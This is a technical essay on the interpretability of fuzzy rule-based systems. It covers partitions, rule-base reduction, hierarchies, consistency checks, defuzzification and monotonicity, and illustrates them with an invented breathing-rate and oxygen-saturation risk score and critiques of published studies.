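People also repeat the limit without much checking. In *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination*, Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026) mention it when choosing how many inputs to use, and cite a paper on desalination with ammonia and carbon dioxide for it.

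Better reasons to keep partitions small are that each extra term multiplies the number of possible rules and that everyday language runs out of distinct words. Few people could say where "fairly low" ends and "lowish" begins. Using the three to five terms that Alonso and colleagues call convenient is a sensible habit, but the memory experiments do not show that readers can manage nine terms and not ten.

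### How learning breaks the conditions, and how to prevent it

Programs often learn fuzzy systems from data by clustering, which means looking for groups of cases that are similar across all the variables at once. Each group becomes a rule, and its spread along each variable becomes a curve that belongs to that rule alone. Ten groups produce ten curves for breathing rate, many of them overlapping, where a person would have drawn three. Castiello, Fanelli and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Fuzzy Partitioning of Classified Data with Variable Granularity*, note that such curves are hard to put into words because they usually violate several conditions. A designer can still label four of them "low", but the word then means something different in each rule.

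Tuning causes problems more gradually. The program starts with a sound partition and moves the curves to fit the data better, until they overlap and leave gaps, like the shifted triangle, or no longer match their labels.

The simplest remedy is to define one partition per variable and use it in every rule, so that "raised" has the same meaning throughout. However, Mencar notes that curves fixed in advance take no account of the structure of the data.

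A designer who wants the curves to adapt can put limits on the tuning. Three separate trapezoids take twelve numbers to describe, but Bodenhofer and Bauer showed that three curves with straight slopes need only four if they are in order, are convex and sum to one. Call these numbers a, b, c and d, in ascending order. The first term applies fully up to a and gives way to the second between a and b. The second applies fully from b to c and gives way to the third between c and d. For the breathing rates of the invented system, the numbers are 15, 20, 20 and 25, with 20 repeated because the middle term has a single peak. A program can adjust the four numbers, and the curves will keep these properties as long as the numbers stay in ascending order.

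Tuning could still move "low" up to 97%, so each number also needs a limit on how far it can move. Requiring a minimum score on the GM3M index would set such a limit, because the index falls as curves move away from their starting positions.

Other remedies repair the curves after learning. Setnes, Babuška and colleagues (1998), in *Similarity measures in fuzzy rule base simplification*, replaced similar fuzzy sets with one common set. Rules that become identical as a result can also be merged. When all the curves for a variable are nearly alike, *An enhanced approach to rule base simplification of first-order Takagi-Sugeno fuzzy inference* removes the variable from the rules' conditions, with barely any loss of accuracy. Merging reduces redundancy, but Mencar warns that the merged partitions often still have inadequate coverage or lack proper terms at the ends of the scale.

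Castiello and colleagues instead built the conditions into the learning. Their method, DC*, uses data with class labels, such as "ill" and "healthy". It first condenses the cases into a few typical examples. It then looks for the fewest cuts along the variables that keep examples of different classes apart, and places trapezoidal fuzzy sets around those cuts so that their membership values sum to one. A variable that needs no cut drops out of the rules.

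None of these methods establishes what a clinician means by "raised", so the designer has to ask. The four numbers are easy to turn into questions, such as up to what rate breathing is definitely normal and from what rate it is definitely raised. If two clinicians answer differently, the designer must decide whose definition the system will use and record the choice.

### Fixed partitions against clustering

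Khaled and colleagues compared a shared partition with clustering on a water treatment problem. The task was to predict water flow in forward osmosis, in which a concentrated solution draws water through a membrane. The 709 laboratory samples were bunched towards the low end of several variables. The researchers split the samples into four subsets by membrane type and orientation, built a separate model for each, and reduced the measurements to three inputs: the molecular weight of the dissolved substance, the osmotic pressure difference and the average flow velocity.

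In the fixed-partition model, each input had three evenly spaced Gaussian curves, labelled low, medium and high, which never moved. That gave 27 possible rules, and removing those that hardly fired left 15. The competing model used Gustafson–Kessel clustering and then merged similar sets. Khaled and colleagues say the fixed model needed "significantly fewer parameters" but do not give totals. The parameter counts and possibility values below are calculated from their formulas and printed rules.

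| | Fixed partitions | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.486 | 0.49 |
| Rules | 15 | 18, of which 4 are distinct |
| Parameters | 78 | 180, or 44 without the repeats |
| Reported similarity of the curves | 0.115 | 2.610 |
| Possibility, closest pair of pressure curves | 0.135 | 0.997 |

The errors are practically equal. The fixed model's error fell from 1.986 to 0.486 when Khaled and colleagues tried 100 settings of a penalty on large coefficients and kept the best. They mention no separate validation data for this search, so 0.486 may be too low. The clustering figure is also the best of 100 runs.

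The claim about size is weaker than it looks because the clustering model's 18 printed rules include only four distinct rules, each printed up to eight times. Four weighted rules would give the same output with fewer parameters than the fixed model has.

The reported similarity scores are also unreliable. Khaled and colleagues define similarity as 1/(1 + S), where S is a distance between two curves, so it cannot exceed 1, and the reported value of 2.610 must be an error. Their conclusion about distinguishability still holds, because two of the clustering model's pressure curves have centres at 0.1 and 0.2 and the same width of 0.6, which makes them too similar for any pair of words to convey the difference.

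The fixed curves have the opposite fault. They cross at a membership of 0.135, far below the usual 0.5, so a pressure midway between low and medium belongs only weakly to either term. Khaled and colleagues set each curve's width to the distance between peaks divided by n + k, where n is the number of terms and k is a positive number that an expert chooses. They used k = 1, but with three terms no positive k raises the crossing above 0.33. Even spacing also places "high" at the top of the data's range, which may not be what a plant engineer calls high.

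Both models are Takagi–Sugeno systems, so the comparison covers only the words in the rules' conditions. The first rule of the tuned model applies when all three inputs are low, which an operator can follow. Its conclusion is the formula flow = 0.15 × molecular weight + 0.56 × pressure difference − 0.15 × velocity + 0.22, with every quantity on a normalised scale. A Mamdani system would need a word instead of this formula, and the study did not test whether replacing the formulas with words would have kept the error as low.

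## Building a rule base that people can inspect

The water treatment model had three inputs with three terms each, which made 27 possible rules. A full grid has one rule for every combination of terms, so m inputs with n terms each need nᵐ rules. With three terms per input, six inputs need 729 rules and ten need 59,049. The shipbreaking model, a fuzzy system that predicts which ships will soon be scrapped, has 15 inputs. *Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking* puts a full grid for it at 14,348,907 rules with only three terms per input.

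Nobody can inspect a list of rules that long, so designers shorten it. This makes the rules easier to read but can remove information a reader would want.

### Ways to shrink the rules

Casillas, Cordón and colleagues survey the main methods in *Interpretability Improvements to Find the Balance Interpretability-Accuracy in Fuzzy Modeling*. The most drastic is to drop an input from the whole model, which divides the size of the grid by the number of that input's terms. In *HILK++*, Alonso and Magdalena (2010) choose the inputs with a decision tree, which ranks them by how well they separate the classes. On a standard dataset of wines from three grape varieties, the tree kept about four of the 13 chemical measurements on average, and in one run later simplification left only flavanoid content and colour intensity. Someone reading those rules cannot tell whether other measurements would have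 worked as well. The number kept also varied between runs on different parts of the data, so the choice depended partly on the sample.

Casillas and colleagues warn that dropping an input can leave several rules with identical conditions. Without saturation, rules 1 and 4 of the invented system would both begin "If rate is Normal", but one concludes that risk is Low and the other that it is Medium. The designer would have to choose one conclusion, and a reader could not tell from the remaining rule that there had been a conflict.

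A less drastic method keeps the input in the system but omits it from rules where it makes little difference. For example, "If rate is High, then risk is High" can replace rules 3 and 6. Such a rule is easier to read, but it applies whatever the value of the missing input. In a system with ten inputs of three terms each, a rule with two conditions covers all 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations of terms for the other eight inputs.

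Shortening a rule may extend it to combinations of inputs that never occurred in the data. In an example from Alonso and Magdalena, a rule assigns a case to class 2 if the first input is Medium and the second is Very high. Their program may delete the second condition if this reduces accuracy only slightly. The shorter rule also applies when the second input is Very low, Low or High, three combinations that none of the original rules covered. If the data contain few such cases, readers can't tell from the accuracy figure whether the extension is right.

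Merging combines rules that have the same conclusion. Rules 5 and 6 become "If rate is Raised or High and saturation is Low, then risk is High." If "or" is computed as the maximum, every score stays the same, because aggregation already kept the higher of the two firing strengths. The only loss is that the trace no longer distinguishes raised from high breathing rates.

Long chains of "or" are hard to read, so some designers write a general rule with exceptions. *HFER* describes a method that starts with broad rules and adds finer ones wherever a broad rule is unreliable. The broad rule stays in the rule base, so a person who reads that rule without its exceptions will misjudge some cases.

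Pruning removes rules that seldom fire. It can greatly shorten a large grid, since real data leave many input combinations empty, but it may also remove rules for rare but dangerous cases. If the training records contained few patients with a raised breathing rate and low saturation, a program might delete rule 5.

### Hierarchies and their intermediate variables

A designer can also split one large system into several small ones. Suppose the invented system also took pulse and temperature, and each of its four inputs had three terms. A full grid would have 81 rules. The designer could instead use one subsystem to combine breathing rate and saturation into "breathing trouble", another to combine pulse and temperature into "signs of infection", and a third to turn those two results into a risk. Each subsystem would need nine rules, for a total of 27. In *Towards a Framework for Capturing Interpretability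 of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*, Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues (2020) give the general formula for two-input subsystems. A hierarchy with m inputs and n terms per input needs (m − 1)n² rules, so ten three-term inputs need 81 rules instead of 59,049.

Having fewer rules helps a reader only if the intermediate variables mean something. A doctor can judge "If breathing trouble is High and signs of infection are Medium, then risk is High" without looking at the other subsystems. If a program had formed the groups and called the results "index 1" and "index 2", the doctor would first have to find out which readings make index 1 High and index 2 Medium. If three rules lead to the first and four to the second, this one rule covers twelve combinations of the original inputs. Tracing all nine rules of the last subsystem in this way gives 9 × 9 = 81 combinations, as many as in the full grid.

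*Generating Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems* presents an algorithm that turns a flat system into a hierarchy with the same output. The paper describes the resulting subsystems as simple and transparent. They are simple because they are small, but an expert may still not recognise the intermediate labels.

A variable with a meaningful name still leaves out some detail. If two patients have the same value for breathing trouble, the last subsystem can't take into account any difference in their breathing rates.

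The designers of the shipbreaking model knew that intermediate variables must make sense. With help from people who knew the data, they grouped the inputs under names such as "Length", "Size" and "Propulsion", and this cut the model to 507 rules. A genetic algorithm then chose the rules, judging each candidate only by how well the final output picked out ships at the end of their lives. Nothing in that process tied "Length" to the length of a ship. The trace for one ship includes these two rules:

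- If overall length is large and length between perpendiculars is medium, then Length is low.
- If gross tonnage is large, Carrying capacity is medium and Length is low, then Size is low.

Dutch inspectors have to explain to a shipping company why they are targeting it. An inspector who relied on these rules would describe the company's large ship as small.

The words for some variables also change between subsystems in the hierarchy. Carrying capacity is low in the output of one subsystem but medium in the input to the next. Propulsion power changes from high to medium, and propulsion from low to medium. This is probably because each subsystem passes on a single defuzzified number, which can fall under a different word in the next one.

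A full trace has seven rules, which the researchers consider too complex for many inspectors. They shorten it with SHAP, an after-the-fact method that estimates how much each input contributed to an output. The shortest version has two rules and, by their calculation, accounts for 85% of the decision. But its last rule includes "Length is low" and "main engine power is medium", and neither variable feeds directly into the model's last subsystem. The model contains no such rule, so the inspector would be reading an after-the-fact explanation presented as a trace.

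Interpretability measures may miss these faults. Razak and colleagues propose scoring each subsystem, combining the scores within each layer, and then weighting the layers. Their framework covers structure but not the meaning of the intermediate variables.

### Checking the rules

A reviewer can check several properties of a finished rule base without knowing how the designer produced it.

| Property | Requirement | Invented system |
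|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For every possible case, some rule fires at 0.5 or more | Met |
| Consistency | No rules with like conditions have opposed conclusions | Met |
| No redundancy | No rule repeats another or falls wholly within it | Met, though rules 5 and 6 could merge |
| Rule length | Each rule has few conditions | Two per rule |
| Rules firing together | Few rules fire for any one case | Between one and four |

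Alonso and colleagues give 0.5 as the usual threshold for completeness. They argue that if every rule that fires has a firing strength below 0.5, the rules do not readily justify the output.

A decision table makes the first two checks easy. It gives each combination of terms its own cell, with the rule number in brackets.

| | Saturation Normal | Saturation Low |
|---|---|---|
| Rate Normal | Low (1) | Medium (4) |
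| Rate Raised | Medium (2) | High (5) |
| Rate High | High (3) | High (6) |

Each cell has exactly one entry, so every combination has a rule and no two rules conflict. The curves meet the coverage condition, so in every case the rule that joins the two best-fitting terms fires at 0.5 or more under the minimum operator. Risk never falls from left to right or from top to bottom. If rule 6 had mistakenly been entered as "Low" instead of "High", the error would be much easier to see in this table than in a list.

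Deleting rule 5 leaves five rules that still sound sensible one at a time, but the table now has a hole in the middle of its right-hand column. These are the scores for three patients with a saturation of 88:

| Breathing rate | With rule 5 | Without rule 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6.73 | 5.00 |
| 20 | 8.33 | No rule fires |
| 21 | 8.28 | 7.74 |

At exactly 20 breaths the output shape is empty, so the centroid formula divides zero by zero. At 19 or 21 a neighbouring rule fires at a strength of only 0.2, but the program still returns a score that looks normal.

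By the 0.5 standard, the gap includes every patient with a breathing rate between 17.5 and 22.5 and a saturation below 92.5. At those saturations, membership in Normal is below 0.5, so rules 1, 2 and 3 are too weak. At those breathing rates, membership in both Normal and High is below 0.5, so rules 4 and 6 are also too weak.

Contradictions are just as easy to miss in the output. Suppose a second clinician adds "If rate is Raised and saturation is Normal, then risk is Low", which contradicts rule 2. For a patient with a rate of 20 and a saturation of 96, both rules fire fully, and the score drops from 5 to 4.17 without the program reporting a conflict.

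Rules can also reach different conclusions in a single case without being inconsistent. At a rate of 17.5 and a saturation of 92.5, rules 1, 2, 4 and 5 all fire at 0.5, and their conclusions span Low, Medium and High. Alonso and colleagues want each rule to dominate in its own region, but they accept moderate overlap because it smooths the transitions. A reviewer should therefore check where the rules overlap and whether the scores there make sense.

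### Combining expert rules with learned rules

Experts often know only part of a problem, and programs that learn rules from data tend to produce too many. In *HILK* (Highly Interpretable Linguistic Knowledge), Alonso, Magdalena and Guillaume (2008) propose a design procedure that uses both expert rules and learned rules. They warn that the two sets may contradict or duplicate each other, so the designer has to combine them carefully.

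An earlier robotics project by the same group gives a worked example. In *Integrating induced knowledge in an expert fuzzy-based system for intelligent motion analysis*, Alonso, Magdalena and colleagues built a system for a ground robot that might hit obstacles its sensors had missed. From seven measurements, the system had to decide whether the robot had stalled, was dragging an obstacle or had raised a false alarm. A full grid would have needed 49,392 rules. The procedure has seven steps:

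1. **Elicit the terms.** The expert chose the variables, their ranges and the number of terms for each, 37 terms in all. The researchers then built partitions that met the usual conditions, and the expert had the final say on what the terms meant.
2. **Write the expert's rules.** The expert wrote one rule for dragging and one for stalling. Together they covered 39% of the cases set aside for learning and 30% of the test cases. The expert did not know how to describe a false alarm.
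3. **Learn rules over the same terms.** The researchers tried several learning methods on 84 recorded cases. One produced 70 rules that covered only 48% of the 83 test cases. A pruned decision tree produced 26 rules that covered all of them.
4. **Merge the two sets.** This gave 28 rules.
5. **Check for conflicts.** Both sets used the same terms, so the researchers could compare the rules word by word instead of comparing curves.
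6. **Simplify.** The program removed unused terms and redundant rules, and it merged neighbouring terms that always appeared together. This left 13 rules and 23 terms, with the same two errors in the test cases as before.
7. **Return the result to the expert.** The expert checks whether the final words and rules still make sense.

The robot paper does not describe the last step, but its printed rules include an overlap that an expert could have considered. Under the expert's own rule, the robot has stalled if its speed dips very deeply, it has a command to move but is not moving, and its sonar reading is neither zero nor changing. Under one of the learned rules, it is dragging an obstacle if the dip is very deep and its width is small or medium. A single case could satisfy both rules. The final system gave no ambiguous result on any recorded case, so this overlap may never matter in practice,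 but the expert is the right person to judge that.

The count of 23 terms also makes the system look simpler than it is, because one of the four remaining terms for the depth of the dip is "small or medium or medium large or large".

HILK++ is a later version of HILK for problems where no expert rules exist. It learns both the curves and the rules from data, then an expert names the curves, some of which may not match any familiar concept. The chapter *Modeling interpretable fuzzy rule-based classifiers for medical decision support* applies HILK to predicting end-stage kidney disease in patients with immunoglobulin A nephropathy.

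The simplification step also depends on the order in which the program examines the rules. Each deletion may use up some of the accuracy that the designer is willing to lose, so an early deletion can rule out a later one. A rule that survives is therefore not necessarily more important than one that the program removed. Alonso and Magdalena put the rules in order with a complexity index, which is the product over all inputs of

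2 − k/n,

where n is the number of terms the input has and k is the number that the rule's condition allows. An input that the rule leaves out has k = n and contributes a factor of 1. Rule 6 scores (2 − 1/3)(2 − 1/2) = 2.5, so the six rules add up to 15. Replacing rules 3 and 6 with "If rate is High, then risk is High" lowers the total to 11.67.

Alonso and Magdalena meant the index to penalise "not", because people in a web poll had preferred rules without it. The printed formula does the opposite. It sets k to n − ½ for a "not" condition, so with three terms "not Low" gets a better score (1.17) than the equivalent "Medium or High" (1.33).

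### Why rule weights harm reading

Some systems give each rule a weight, usually between 0 and 1, and multiply the rule's firing strength by it. Casillas and colleagues list these weights among the extensions of fuzzy systems and note that a similar parameter lets a model fit data more closely. By changing the weights, a program can adjust the output without changing the wording of any rule.

A reader cannot tell from a rule's weight how much the rule matters. Suppose rule 2 has a weight of 0.5. For a patient with a breathing rate of 20 and a saturation of 96, only rule 2 fires. Halving its strength lowers the Medium triangle, but the shape still balances at 5, so the score stays the same. At a rate of 22, rule 3 fires too, and the same weight raises the score from 5.38 to 5.68. The effect of a weight depends on which other rules fire, so the reader would have to work it out case by case.

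Weights also undermine the shared vocabulary. Under the minimum operator,

0.5 × min(p, q) = min(0.5p, 0.5q),

so halving a rule's strength has the same effect as halving the curves in its condition. In rule 2, "Raised" would then never apply to a degree above 0.5, while in rule 5 it could still reach 1. The same word would have two meanings, which is what a single partition for all the rules should prevent. If a rule is too strong, a designer can keep the rule base readable by changing its conclusion, adding a condition or redrawing a term for every rule at once.

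### Tools for inspection

Decision tables work best for two inputs. With six three-term inputs, a reviewer would need 81 tables of nine cells each.

Larger rule bases need other tools, such as the fuzzy inference-grams, or fingrams, introduced in *Fingrams* (2013). A fingram is a graph in which each point is a rule and each line joins two rules that fire for the same case. For the patient with a breathing rate of 22 and a saturation of 93, lines would join every pair among rules 2, 3, 5 and 6. Over a whole dataset, a strong link between two rules suggests redundancy if their conclusions are the same, and may indicate a conflict if their conclusions are opposed. *Design and analysis of fuzzy systems supported by social network analysis techniques*, a thesis from the Spanish research centre CiTIUS, describes graphs for a complete dataset, which would suit the safety officer, and for a single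 case, which would suit the nurse.

A fingram shows only what happens in the dataset used to build it. If no patient in the records had raised breathing and low saturation, the fingram would look the same with or without rule 5. Similarly, a fingram for the robot would miss the overlap in its rules if no recorded case satisfied both rules.

An output surface avoids this limitation by plotting the score for every combination of two inputs. Without rule 5, the surface would have a gap at a rate of 20 and saturations of 90 or less. The surface also shows how the curves affect the score. The redrawn "Low" saturation, which applied fully up to 97%, would leave the decision table unchanged but spread high scores across most of the surface. If the system has more than two inputs, the reviewer has to hold the rest fixed, so each plot shows only a slice of the system.

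These checks apply to one version of a system, so a reviewer needs to know that it is the version in use. IEEE 1855, a standard from 2016, provides a file format for this purpose that different programs can read. It grew out of the Fuzzy Markup Language, which Giovanni Acampora began developing in 2004. The file is structured text that lists the variables, the numbers that define each curve, the rules and any weights, the operators and the defuzzification method.

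A team can also keep every version of a text file and compare any two line by line, which would reveal a changed curve, such as the redrawn "Low". The comparison does not show why somebody made a change, so the team has to record the reason and who approved it. An auditor can also search the file for weights other than 1.

The format includes a default value for cases in which no rule fires, and the language's published schema sets it to 0 unless the designer chooses another value. If somebody deleted rule 5 from the invented system, a patient with a breathing rate of 20 and a saturation of 88 would receive a score of 0, the lowest possible risk, instead of 8.33.

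## Where the computed number departs from the rules

The invented system passes the checks for completeness and consistency, and its six rules are short enough to memorise. A nurse could know all six, agree with them, and still be wrong about the scores. The rules determine which words apply to a patient and how strongly, but turning those words into a number requires further choices, including the operator for "and", the definition of implication and the method of defuzzification. *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* lists these choices among the main design parameters of a fuzzy controller, alongside the rules, but none of them appears in the printed rules.

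### One rule base, several scores

For the patient with a breathing rate of 22 and a saturation of 93, one rule gives Medium at strength 0.6 and three rules give High at 0.4. The centroid is 5.38, and the mean of the maxima, which the steam engine controller used, is 5.

Another common method replaces each concluding curve with a single point, say 0 for Low, 5 for Medium and 10 for High, and takes an average weighted by firing strength. If the program first merges rules with the same conclusion by keeping the strongest, the score is

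(0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 7.0.

If every rule counts separately, it is

(0.6 × 5 + 3 × 0.4 × 10) / (0.6 + 3 × 0.4) = 8.33.

A hospital that calls a doctor at a score of 7 would do so under the last two methods but not the first two, even though the six rules are the same.

The gap between 7.0 and 8.33 comes from agreement between rules, which the maximum does not count. Pham and Castellani (2002), in *Action aggregation and defuzzification in Mamdani-type fuzzy systems*, object that taking the maximum sometimes discards the contribution of entire rules. But rules 3, 5 and 6, which all support High, are hardly three independent pieces of evidence, because they draw on the same two readings. Counting them separately also makes the score depend on how the designer wrote them. Merging rules 5 and 6 with "or" leaves this patient's score unchanged under the maximum, but lowers it from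 8.33 to 7.86 when every rule is counted.

The mean of the maxima can jump when a small change in input changes which conclusion is strongest. At a saturation of 93, raising the rate from 22.4 to 22.6 moves the score from 5 to 8.8, because High replaces Medium as the strongest conclusion. The centroid moves only from 5.55 to 5.65. *An Overview of the Fuzzy Axiomatic Systems and Characterizations* includes continuity among its axioms for defuzzification, meaning that a small change in membership should not cause a big change in the result. It lists the middle of the maxima as satisfying four other axioms, but not continuity.

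### Scores that never reach the ends

When High applies fully, its curve is a right-angled triangle that rises from 5 to 10. It balances two-thirds of the way along, at 5 + (2/3) × 5 = 8.33. Low balances at 1.67 for the same reason. Clipping either curve moves its balance point towards the middle of the scale, so every score lies between 1.67 and 8.33. A patient breathing 40 times a minute with a saturation of 70 scores 8.33 out of 10, and no patient could reach the threshold of a ward protocol that called for action at 9.

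Pham and Castellani think it can be desirable to avoid extreme outputs when the mapping is only approximate. A designer who wants outputs closer to the ends of the scale can narrow the curves for Low and High so that they balance nearer to 0 and 10, but this also reduces their influence, because the centroid weights each conclusion by its area. In the invented system, Medium already has twice the area of High, so it counts double when both apply fully. Area also builds up quickly at low strengths. A triangle clipped at strength w keeps w(2 − w) of its area, so a rule firing at only 0.2 contributes 36% of its full area.

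The result is easiest to see in patients with normal saturation, where only rules 2 and 3 matter:

| Breathing rate | Medium | High | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 22.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.60 |
| 24.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 7.38 |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | 8.33 |

A breathing rate of 22.5 breaths per minute is halfway between Raised and High, so a reader of the two rules would expect it to score about 6.7, halfway between 5 and 8.33. It scores 5.60. As the rate rises from Raised to High, the last half-breath per minute adds more to the score than the first two and a half.

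Pham and Castellani demonstrated the same distortion by using small fuzzy systems to reproduce a straight line. With five evenly spaced terms, the mean of the maxima produced a staircase and the centroid wobbled around the line. When they used three terms and made the two end curves ten times narrower to extend the range, the centroid's output became almost flat, with a sharp step at each end. They recommend the height method, a weighted average that uses the balance point of each concluding curve, which followed the line closely in both tests. The distortion comes from the geometry of the areas, so it would also affect targets that are harder to reproduce than a straight line.

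### Flat stretches and dips

At a saturation of 93, every breathing rate from 20 to 22 gives the same score. Saturation is Normal to degree 0.6 and Low to degree 0.4. Because each rule takes the minimum of its conditions, rule 2 stays at 0.6 as long as the rate is Raised to at least that degree, which is true up to 22. Rule 5 stays at 0.4 for the same reason. Rules 3 and 6, which cover a High rate, rise from 0 to 0.4 over this range, but they have the same conclusion as rule 5 and never exceed it. Medium therefore stays at 0.6 and High at 0.4, so the score stays at 5.38 and a nurse watching it would see no change as the patient's breathing got faster.

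At a saturation of 90 the score moves the wrong way. Saturation is now fully Low, so only rules 5 and 6 can fire when the rate is between 20 and 25, and both conclude that risk is High. At a rate of 20, rule 5 fires fully and the score is 8.33. At 22.5, both rules fire at 0.5, and the High curve loses everything above half its height. What remains is a slope from 5 to 7.5, with area 0.625 and balance point 6.67, and a level stretch from 7.5 to 10, with area 1.25 and balance point 8.75:

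(0.625 × 6.67 + 1.25 × 8.75) / 1.875 = 8.06.

At a rate of 25, rule 6 fires fully and the score is 8.33 again. At 22.5, clipping cut off the peak, which sits at the far right of the scale, so the balance point moved left. If the ward's threshold were 8.2, a patient whose breathing quickened from 20 to 22.5 would drop off the list and return to it at 25.

The dip is larger at a saturation of 91, where the score falls from 6.73 at a breathing rate of 20 to 6.30 at 22.5. None of the rules lowers the risk for faster breathing, and the dip cannot be traced to any single rule.

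### What a Mamdani rule asserts

The minimum in a Mamdani rule joins condition and conclusion as a conjunction, so "if the rate is High, then risk is High" means "the rate is High and the risk is High". People tend to read the rule as a constraint, under which a high rate requires a high risk. Dubois and Prade (1996), in *What are fuzzy rules and how to use them*, call such conjunctive rules possibility rules. The better the condition fits, the more possible the values in the conclusion become, whereas in a true implication a better fit rules out more of the other values.

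The program also combines rules differently under the two readings. It takes the maximum for possibility rules, so each further rule can only widen the set of possible outputs, and the minimum for constraints, so each further rule can only narrow it.

This matters for both faults described in the previous section. Without rule 5, the outline is empty for a patient with a rate of 20 and a saturation of 88, as if no risk were possible. If the rules were constraints, every risk would be possible, which fairly describes ignorance. The other fault was an added rule that gave Low risk to patients for whom rule 2 gives Medium. A Mamdani system lays the two curves side by side and averages them. Constraints would leave only the overlap between Low and Medium, which peaks at 0.5, so no value would be fully possible and the contradiction would be visible. Dubois and Prade complain that the fuzzy control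 literature had neglected such coherence checks, although they look important for validation.

The conjunctive reading can be defended. Van Broekhoven (2007), in *Monotonicity aspects of linguistic fuzzy models*, points out that it coincides with the implicative reading when the terms are ordinary sets that do not overlap and every term has exactly one rule. A complete and consistent rule base can therefore arguably be read as a set of implications, but only approximately once the terms are fuzzy. Switching to real implications would not remove the dips, however. Van Broekhoven tried nine combinations of operators and found that none guarantees that the output changes in a sensible direction when there are two inputs.

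### When worse readings can never lower the score

A system is monotone if raising any input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. For saturation, where lower is worse, the direction is reversed. Van Broekhoven worked out which Mamdani systems are monotone under the centroid and published the results with Bernard De Baets in *Only smooth rule bases can generate monotone Mamdani-Assilian models* (2009).

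The analysis assumes that all terms are triangles or trapezoids, that the terms of each variable sum to one, and that every combination of input terms has exactly one rule. The same operator serves for "and" and for shaping the conclusion. A rule base is monotone if moving to a higher input term never leads to a lower conclusion. It is smooth if moving one input by one term changes the conclusion by at most one term. Van Broekhoven proved that a system is monotone if it belongs to one of these five types:

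| Inputs | Operator | Rule base | Conditions on the concluding terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimum | Monotone | No rule concludes with the lowest or highest term, and all slopes are equally long |
| 1 | Łukasiewicz | Monotone | Same as for the minimum |
| 1 | Product | Monotone | None |
| 2 | Product | Monotone and smooth | None |
| 3 | Product | Monotone and smooth | Same as for the minimum, and all flat tops are equally long |

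These conditions guarantee monotonicity, but a system outside the table may still be monotone. Van Broekhoven did not investigate systems with more than three inputs.

The invented system uses the minimum with two inputs, a combination missing from the table because of Van Broekhoven's counterexample. The counterexample has four neighbouring rules, three of which share a conclusion while the fourth has the next higher one. In any system with that pattern, the score falls somewhere, whatever the shape of the concluding terms. Rules 2, 3, 5 and 6 of the invented system form the mirror image of this pattern, with one Medium and three Highs.

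The dip at a saturation of 90 has a simpler cause. Only the rate matters there, so the system behaves as if it had one input. It breaks the condition in the first row because High, the highest term, slopes on only one side. Van Broekhoven's remedy for such terms is to compute on a longer scale, with an unused term at each end, and map the result back. If High were a full triangle from 5 to 15, the score at a saturation of 90 would be 10 at all three rates, but at 91 it would still fall from 8.79 to 8.53.

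Replacing the minimum with the product in both places removes the dips. In the decision table, no single step changes the risk by more than one word, so the rule base is smooth as well as monotone. Multiplying a curve by 0.5 lowers it without moving its balance point, so the score at a saturation of 90 stays at 8.33 as the rate rises from 20 to 25.

The score still has a flat stretch at 93, now with a value of 5.51. As the rate rises from 20 to 22, the product shrinks Medium and High by the same factor, and the centroid stays put because it depends only on their ratio. A monotone score may therefore still stay constant when a reader would expect it to change.

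Dvořák and Štěpnička's *Mamdani-Assilian rules* gives another reason why abrupt rule bases cause trouble. Researchers usually want rules that do not conflict, and want a case that exactly fits a rule's condition to yield exactly that rule's conclusion. In the standard setting, rules have these properties if and only if the relationship they describe is continuous, so rules for something that jumps, such as a legal limit, cannot have them.

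### The stability question of 1976

Engineers discussed a related worry as early as January 1976, at a workshop at Queen Mary College whose proceedings appeared as *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning*, edited by Mamdani and Gaines (1976). According to the report of the discussion, P. H. Hammond of the Warren Spring Laboratory was concerned that designers built fuzzy controllers by trial and error, with no suitable theory of stability. Such a theory would show in advance whether a controller and its plant settle, oscillate or run away.

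Mamdani replied that a stability proof applies to a mathematical model, which may not be exact, so it never justifies full confidence. He added that runaway instability could not arise because the rules were common sense, and that tuning could cure oscillation, which was less serious.

The point about models is sound, but it applies to every controller and is no reason to skip the analysis. The claim about runaway conflicts with another paper in the same proceedings. G. A. Carter and M. J. Hague of the British Steel Corporation used fuzzy rules to control the water added to an iron ore mix, and compared them in simulation with a conventional controller. At the onset of instability, the fuzzy controller "gave a more gradual run away" but did not prevent one.

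Their plant also shows why sensible rules are not enough. Adding water makes the mix more permeable to air up to a peak, after which the mix turns to sludge and permeability falls. The rule "If permeability is too low, add water" is common sense on the dry side of the peak, but on the wet side it lowers permeability further each time it fires. Carter and Hague reported that changes in the raw material did little harm provided the plant stayed out of the wet region. Mamdani, Procyk and Baaklini, also in the proceedings, describe the relation behind such rules as mainly monotonicity between a plant's input and its output. A reader cannot confirm that assumption about the plant by reading the rules.

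The controller still performed well in a trial on the real plant, where it reduced the variation in permeability by 40% compared with manual control. The conventional controller achieved 33% in a similar trial. Twenty-six years after the workshop, Pham and Castellani still named unsuitability for stability analysis as the main shortcoming of Mamdani systems, but noted that many applications do not need such analysis. A risk score that a nurse reads and acts on probably does not need it. H. D. Smith said much the same at the workshop about air traffic control, where he expected a person to stay in the loop. But Mamdani's inference from sensible rules to sensible behaviour also fails for the risk score, because of the arithmetic alone.

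### Showing, testing and choosing

The easiest remedy is to print the degrees of Low, Medium and High beside the score, with the rule trace underneath. A patient with a rate of 20 and a saturation of 96 scores exactly 5 because rule 2 fires fully and no other rule fires. A patient with a rate of 17.5 and a saturation of 92.5 also scores exactly 5, but Low, Medium and High each apply to degree 0.5. The fuzzy output has a clear peak for the first patient, but for the second it is flat across the whole scale and favours no level of risk. With the degrees printed, a nurse could see this at a glance.

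The designer has to search for dips in the score, because nobody will notice them in individual cases. Whole-number breathing rates from 10 to 30 and saturations from 85 to 100 give 336 imaginary patients. A program can compare each patient with one who breathes once more per minute and with one whose saturation is a point lower, then list every pair in which the worse reading has the lower score. The grid has to be finer than the fuzzy terms. A test at rates of only 15, 20 and 25 would miss the dip between 20 and 25, because the score is 8.33 at both. With ten inputs, a full grid is too large to check, so the designer has to sample pairs at random or rely on a proof that the score never dips.

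Someone must also specify whether the score should rise or fall as each input increases. In a real clinical system, very slow breathing would be dangerous too, so risk should fall and then rise as the breathing rate increases.

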